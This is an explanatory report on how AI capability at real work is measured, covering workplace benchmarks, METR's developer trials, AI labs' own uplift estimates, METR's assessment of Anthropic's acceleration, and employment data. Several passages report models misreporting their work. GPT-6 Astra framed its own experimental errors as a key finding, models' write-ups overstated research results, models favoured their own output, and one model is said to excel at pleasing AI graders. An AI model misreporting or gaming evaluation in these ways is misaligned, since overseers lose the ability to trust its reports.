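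AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, presents work more as it arrives in an office. An agent gets a project that would take weeks, along with thousands of source files such as chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports, and has to find the relevant information. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in June, based on how many grading criteria each model met and on side-by-side comparisons of analysis and presentation (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It met every criterion on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

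A long list of criteria should make perfect work rare. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰). To complete nine tasks in ten, it would need to meet each criterion 99.5% of the time. Real criteria overlap, so the true numbers are less extreme. Still, the share of criteria a model meets can rise for a long time before it completes many tasks, and its completion rate can then rise quite suddenly.

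SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, objects to how GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose their fields. It argues that a test of the best models should cover the work where they are most valuable, because many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of using them. Its own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners in fields such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. When GDPx launched on 1 November 2026, the top score was 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%.

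These scores are weak evidence about the average office job, because SemiAnalysis wanted a test that even the best models would mostly fail. The scores also depend on safety filters, which sometimes block work on cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). The main leaderboard counts a blocked task as a failure. Kan and colleagues think either including or excluding those fields is defensible. An employer whose biologists can't get answers because of the filters would include them.

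The software around an AI model can matter as much as the model. MBABench 2.0 has 101 tasks, written by experts, that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. Snorkel AI reports that OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of them when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 7.9% when it ran in ChatGPT.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Tests that cover the whole economy have to use tasks that outsiders can understand and grade. Epoch AI has instead tested models on its own work and judged them by the standards it applies to its staff.

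Epoch began with three tasks, which its researcher Anson Ho described in February 2026. Ho first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The new site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 then drafted an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, which is tedious and takes Ho about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. OpenAI's Atlas browser agent got the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes.

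Ho gave AI a 10% chance of being able to build the interface by the end of 2026, a 5% chance for the article and a 10% chance for the publishing job. The median dates ranged from late 2027 for the interface to late 2028 or early 2029 for the article. Ho found writing the article easier than building the interface, but expected AI to take longer to learn it, partly because the quality of writing is hard to measure.

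In October Epoch AI ran a larger test, with six models and 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the same context as a new hire, including its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The score was the percentage of the criteria for a human employee that the model's work met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

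Epoch AI then tested newer models, and Hong (2026) published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on 17 November, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra as "a new standard for professional work". Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, and Fable 5.2 scored 82%. None of the six models fully met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

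The 17-point gap is surprising, because the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores and GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead on GDPx. Some of the gap may be luck, since there were so few tasks, but it fits other people's experience of GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly. A model like that should do better on precisely specified tasks than on Epoch's.

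The most common failures involved judgment. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limits too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. In November's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so having a model check its own work would not have solved the problem.

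Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. The criteria it meets may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. Repairing a piece that meets 82% of the criteria may still be much faster than starting from nothing, although Ho's experience with the article shows that this isn't always so.

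The finding that no model met the standard on any task also understates what AI can do. Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the remaining set will always make AI look unable to do the job. A measure of how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over would also have to count the removed tasks.

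#### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI also tested models on a much harder task, inventing an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two models had never seen the human method. They ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

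This is a hard comparison for AI because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked. Most human researchers given the same problem and budget would probably not have matched it either. The result shows that these models could not replace the best recent human work in this area, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two case studies can't establish how often agents fail. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks have encouraged too much optimism about open-ended research because they mostly cover narrow problems with a clear measure of success.

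### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most of these scores describe a single attempt or an average over several, but an employer often needs to know whether a system will succeed every time. If a system has a 70% chance of completing a task and each attempt is independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, but all five times only 17% of the time. Someone could honestly report any of these three figures as the system's ability to do the task.

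The figure that matters depends on the work. If a computer can check a mathematical proof, one correct attempt in a hundred is enough. A company running its monthly payroll needs every attempt to be right, or a person to catch the errors.

Kelly and colleagues at Google measured this gap in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, basing them on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. These aren't professional tasks, but they are so easy that a lack of expertise can't explain the inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can perform and hide how poorly it sometimes does.

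Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This matters at work because much office software is designed to be looked at and clicked. In February Epoch AI noted that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. AI has improved quickly at some visual tasks since then. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the lowest difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that a model plays by clicking on the screen. At the highest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, against an estimated 85% for top human players.

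Models have the same problem with paid work such as accounting. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks set in ten simulated companies, which Mercor developed with Ramp, a finance software company. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt, but models rarely succeeded consistently. Mercor considers this inconsistency more important than the ranking. Accounts have to balance every month, so if a system gets them right only in some months, an accountant still has to check them all.

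An average also can't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time, as GPT-5 did with many of METR's tasks, or fails unpredictably, so that someone has to check all its work. Telling the two apart requires repeated attempts at the same task, which is expensive when experts have to grade each attempt by hand.

### Colleagues, responsibility and physical work

Even the most realistic of these tests starts after someone has decided what needs doing. In many jobs, that decision is a large part of the work. A client might ask for a new website when the real problem is that nobody answers the phone, and a good consultant would find this out by talking to people. GDPval's requests describe the finished product, and the Remote Labor Index supplies a brief clear enough for a freelancer to have finished the job. Epoch's tasks leave more to the model's judgment, and models do worst on the open-ended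 ones.

These tests also mostly leave out colleagues. An employee can ask what a request means, notice that two managers want different things, or learn that a deadline has moved. A recent test, ORGWorld, simulates some of this by putting agents through nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The best result makes it doubtful that changing duties are beyond AI in principle, and the wide spread means that what AI can do depends a lot on the model. But each simulation ends after nine hours, so it doesn't test whether an agent can keep working with a colleague it misled the day before.

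The tests also don't measure responsibility. A wrong figure that would only lower a test score can lead to a fine if it appears in a tax return. When Ho tested the agent that was moving an article into Epoch's newsletter, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled text to more than ten thousand subscribers. The text wasn't sent, but Ho was watching and ready to step in. If a person has to watch the whole time, the agent saves very little labour, even when it does everything right.

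Some features of the tests make AI look worse than it would in an office. The models Epoch tested got one attempt with no feedback, while an employee using AI can correct it halfway through, give it better examples or try another model. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and thought that heavier users might get better results from the same systems. Ho also expected the bottleneck to move as AI improved. If AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. So even if AI could do every task in today's job description, a person might still have different work to do.

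None of these tests include physical work. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick (2026) warns in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that this definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people. It also leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks.

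## Studies of how much AI speeds up work

Most people who use AI at work use it for parts of a job and do the rest themselves, so an agent that would fail a test when working alone may still save them a lot of time. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work, so 2x means twice as fast. For people who write software, estimates range from 0.84x, which is a slowdown, to about 12x. Better models explain part of that spread, since the lowest figure comes from early 2025 and the highest from late 2026. Much of the rest comes from differences in method.

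### Randomised trials

The first widely cited studies found large gains. In a 2023 experiment, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. Novices resolved 34% more, while the most experienced agents gained little.

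Later studies found that AI sometimes made work worse. In a trial with 758 management consultants, GPT-4 made them about 25% faster on tasks that suited it. But on a task the researchers picked because GPT-4 was bad at it, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The final 2025 version of the customer-support study also found small declines in quality among the best agents.

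For a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 expert developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer chose tasks from their own to-do list, broke large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each piece would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Because this compares the same people doing their real work with and without AI, differences in skill between AI users and everyone else can't explain the result.

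In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Dubach (2026) calls the difference between this belief and the measured result a perception gap of 39 points.

These developers were probably among the people AI could help least, because they knew their projects so well. On repairs to METR's own software, AI agents had performed more like outside contractors than like the maintainers, who were much faster. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant who works on the LessWrong forum's code finds it believable that AI slowed them down in early 2025, but finds the same claim much harder to believe about models released in the following months.

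METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones together submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Tasks from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2x |
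| 47 new developers | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI helped. METR still thinks it did, and that the true speedup was larger than the raw figures. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

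If developers hold back even a few such tasks, a trial can miss most of the gain. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 5% less time with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 19, an uplift of 2.9x. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the measured uplift is 1.05x.

METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but those developers may be the heaviest users of AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people unwilling to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken them.

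Some of these problems could make AI look more useful in the trial than it is in ordinary work. Developers told METR that when they have agents, they choose different kinds of tasks that suit AI. If nobody would have spent 20 hours doing a task by hand, finishing it in two hours with AI doesn't save 18 hours.

A reanalysis suggests that developers can partly predict which tasks AI will speed up. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. These gains are modest, but the data contain only tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI.

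METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that recent models cause "material acceleration", but it called its own data very weak evidence of its size.

### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies mostly estimate the speedup by asking their staff how much faster they work. In a forum post, wunan cites an Anthropic system card (a document that a company publishes with a new model) in which heavy users of Claude reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, probably because a few people gave very high answers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated about four times their usual output with Claude Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November employees were informally reporting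 about 12x from internal models.

The figures come from different groups of people, so they are a poor guide to how fast uplift has grown. They also depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. Developers in METR's first trial guessed badly, overestimating their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made the same error, their 4x would be 2.7x. But there is no reason to expect exactly the same error, because someone who has worked with agents for a year may judge their effect better, or may have forgotten how long things used to take.

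In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also doubts the 4x figure. It would like Anthropic to define the quantity precisely and publish senior researchers' estimates of it, or preferably to let outsiders do the interviews. Without a definition, one respondent might count lines of code as "output" while another counts useful results.

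Lines of code are easy to count but are a poor measure of useful work, because a model can write ten lines where a person would have written two. A much-quoted forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code relied on this measure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer and said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

#### How much research AI carries out

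Surveys aside, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to measure how much of their research AI does. In September OpenAI said that its agents do three days' work for every day its researchers work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If all of that work were as useful as a researcher's own, researchers and agents together would get four times as much done as the researchers alone. The gain would be much smaller if the agents mostly run experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run.

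In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. At those rates, delegating serving code saves time only if a researcher can check it in less than a quarter of the time they would take to write it. For monitoring, checking can take up to nearly four-fifths of the time the researcher would need to do the task.

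The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. This overstates the cost to OpenAI, which doesn't pay list prices for its own models. But these researchers still use far more AI than almost any other office worker, which limits how far their experience applies elsewhere.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts work as led by AI when the AI makes the more consequential decisions, and distinguishes this from work on which AI collaborates with people (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

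Anthropic's own models rated how much of a project another copy of Claude led. They may have overstated it, since Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work. A consistent bias would affect the level more than the trend, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss.

The 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, not the increase in how much people get done. If people would otherwise have done all of that work themselves and now spend no time on it, they can do about 1.35 times as much in total (1/0.74). The true multiple could be higher, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because people still supervise the work it leads.

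How much AI can lead research depends on its judgment as well as its coding. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in research sessions with the choices people made. Its best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Anthropic still considered people better at the harder tasks of choosing which problem to work on and recognising that a whole approach will not work.

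### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Developers spend only part of their time writing code. Dubach puts the share at 25% to 35% of software development. If coding takes up a fraction *f* of a project and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the uplift for the whole project is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. If *f* is 30%, making coding four times as fast speeds up the project by only 1.29x. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be 1.43x, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before.

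Faster coding can also slow down other steps. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewers have four times as much code to read, the code waits longer for review, which offsets some of the time programmers save. AI can help with reviewing too, but then somebody has to decide how far to trust its reviews of AI-written code.

Computing power, or compute, also limits AI research. A researcher with a new idea for training models has to test it, and a test may occupy thousands of chips for days. Having four times as many ideas doesn't help much if the company can't run more experiments. Researchers can partly get around this limit by using AI to choose better experiments or find bugs before starting one.

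Cotra estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If each accounted for half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If better methods accounted for two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

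Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour if compute stays the same. For discovery to go two to three times as fast, researchers' labour would need an uplift of four to nine times. The table applies the same assumptions to other figures, with methods supplying between half and two-thirds of past progress.

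| Uplift to researchers' labour | Pace of better methods | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.1x | about 1.05x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x to 1.3x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| 12x | 3.5x | 2.2x to 2.6x |

A speedup like the one METR measured in late 2025 would therefore have almost no noticeable effect on the pace of AI progress. Doubling that pace would require AI to do much more than help people type code.

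Cotra thinks the required uplift is by now around 10x, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Faster progress uses these up sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. Cotra admits that the estimate is very uncertain. It is fairly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report, but both numbers are so rough that their agreement is weak evidence. Cotra compares a 10x uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving every researcher nine assistants, who would need instructions and get in each other's way.

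### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then examined how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

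METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence it could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

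The estimate depends a lot on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Including unreleased models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card was about 1.7, and says newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in pace.

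When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR leaves open two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its scores may be the better guide to real ability. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the estimate depends heavily on small changes near the top of the scale.

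Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of the index, and METR has to rule out something similar in late 2025. But METR's comparison period starts in March 2024 and so consists almost entirely of the faster years, which means Anthropic's recent pace doesn't look fast merely by comparison with a slow period.

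#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would now be about 1.18. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it.

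Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high. METR ruled out the compute used to train the final models, but companies also use compute to test researchers' ideas. If AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, compute produces 45% of the gain, and AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

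This is a good objection, though its strength partly depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, one could say that AI caused the whole increase. But Tadepalli's lower share is the better one for estimating what AI would do for a company that can't buy more chips. If that share is one half, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

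METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so people still do the most important work. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggest that such contributions could come soon. METR's finding is consistent with Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's research only if that 26% mostly excludes the most important parts.

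#### The redacted evidence

Readers can't check the conclusion about AI's role because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence probably wouldn't have settled the question, but it would have let outsiders debate it.

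For now they have to decide how far to trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR says it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

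Most people close to the question hadn't expected this result, which counts somewhat in its favour. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after reading the assessment.

Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction over the autumn. In August it said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Its later filing for a stock-market listing said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra, who did not work on her METR colleagues' assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.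 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

### Reconciling the estimates

The speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x in METR's trial is compatible with the roughly 10x that Cotra infers for Anthropic. The trial used tools from late 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6, and most of its participants were volunteers who were willing to do half their tasks without AI. Anthropic's researchers have unreleased models and use them for work that AI companies have a strong incentive to make AI good at. Still, the difference is far too large to confidently attribute to better models.

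A trial gives the best evidence that AI caused a change in speed, because it randomizes when people may use AI. But it covers only the people and tasks included, and models may have improved a lot by the time the results come out. A survey is quicker and can include the work that developers kept out of METR's trial, but it relies on people's guesses about how their work would have gone without AI. When a survey and a trial of the same work give different results, as they did in 2025, the trial deserves more weight.

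METR's assessment is based on how fast Anthropic's models improved, so it doesn't depend on staff guessing how fast they would have worked without AI. If they had only felt faster, or had produced a lot of useless code, the models wouldn't have improved at twice the old rate. But the assessment can't compare Anthropic with a similar company working without AI over the same period, so it gives fairly good evidence that progress sped up and much weaker evidence of why.

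None of these studies is a good guide to how much AI speeds up work in most other jobs. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments that a computer can score, and AI improves fastest at that kind of work. An insurance adjuster or a school administrator with the same model might gain much less, and neither can get $2,400 worth of AI a day.

METR has proposed several ways to repair its trials. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks that suit AI, but the trials would no longer measure developers' own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to be selective about which tasks they submit, but those who don't want to work without AI would be even less likely to sign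 up. METR would also need many more participants to detect the same effect.

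## Adoption, employment and output up to late 2026

Outside software and AI research, evidence of what AI has changed comes mainly from surveys, payroll records and national accounts. It arrives more slowly than test results, and much of it stops in mid-2026.

### Firms, workers and hours

In early 2026, 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, according to a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms that excluded shops and wholesalers (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The share ranged from 64% of firms with 20 to 49 employees to 83% of those with at least 1,000. Firms used AI mainly in support functions. Only 31% of the firms using it, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. Firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment.

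In November, four Federal Reserve staff economists reviewed the U.S. evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that AI adoption is growing rapidly among both firms and consumers, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payrolls (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), cites different surveys of workers in its August and November 2025 versions. In the survey cited in November, 46% of respondents used language models at work by mid-2025. In the one cited in August, 23% of employed people had used generative AI for work in the past week and 9% used it every working day. The timing of the surveys may explain some of the difference, but the 46% also includes people who had not used a model at work in the past week.

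Adoption figures for firms and workers would differ even if everyone answered accurately. For example, an economy might have nine firms with 20 employees each and one with 1,000. The large firm and three of the small ones use AI, and in those four firms a quarter of the employees use it for a tenth of their working time. A survey of firms would put adoption at 40%, and a survey of workers would put it at 22%. AI would be involved in about 2% of all working hours. Weighting the firms by size would raise the firm figure to about 90%, because the four firms that use AI employ that share of the workers.

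Survey answers are also imperfect. A manager may not know that employees use a chatbot without permission, or may count a small trial that nobody kept using. The Banque de France addresses part of this problem by asking whether a firm's use is experimental, limited or intensive.

The share of working time that involves AI is closer to what the forecasts were about. On one forecasting panel's measure, it was 5.7% at the end of 2025, or about two hours and 17 minutes of a 40-hour week. If half of all workers used AI, the average user spent about four and a half hours a week with it. That time includes the person's own typing, reading and checking, so it isn't the share of work that AI did. The measure will also become less informative as agents improve. If someone spends ten minutes on a request and an agent then works on it alone all afternoon, the total might rise by only ten minutes.

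### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI may already be affecting jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. It follows full-time employees at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million people each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

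From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left young people's employment in the most exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not measure the share of young people who lost their jobs. A school leaver who trains as an electrician instead of a bookkeeper widens the gap by raising employment in less exposed jobs and lowering it in more exposed ones, without ever being out of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%.

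Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would equal at most about 1.2% of the firms' total employment in November 2022. This share is small because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the people in the data, and only 57% of them started out in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% overall.

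The gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 on the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer. The increase looks larger in headlines about successive versions of the study, which reported 13%, then 16%, then 19%, but the first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm.

Employers adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs where AI might have an effect. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work on Californian unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

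To look for AI's role more directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, and the association was much weaker for older workers. Employment did not show a similar decline where people mostly used Claude for help with their own work. This is good evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why interest rates or disrupted schooling would produce the same pattern.

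### Interest rates, education and the hiring slump

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, and some technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. Young people might therefore have had trouble finding office jobs in 2023 even without AI.

One way to test such explanations is to compare occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in another respect, such as how strongly their employment reacts to interest rates. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms that have been in the data since 2018, so its first figure differs slightly from the 19% above.

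| Held constant | Employment gap, ages 22 to 25 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

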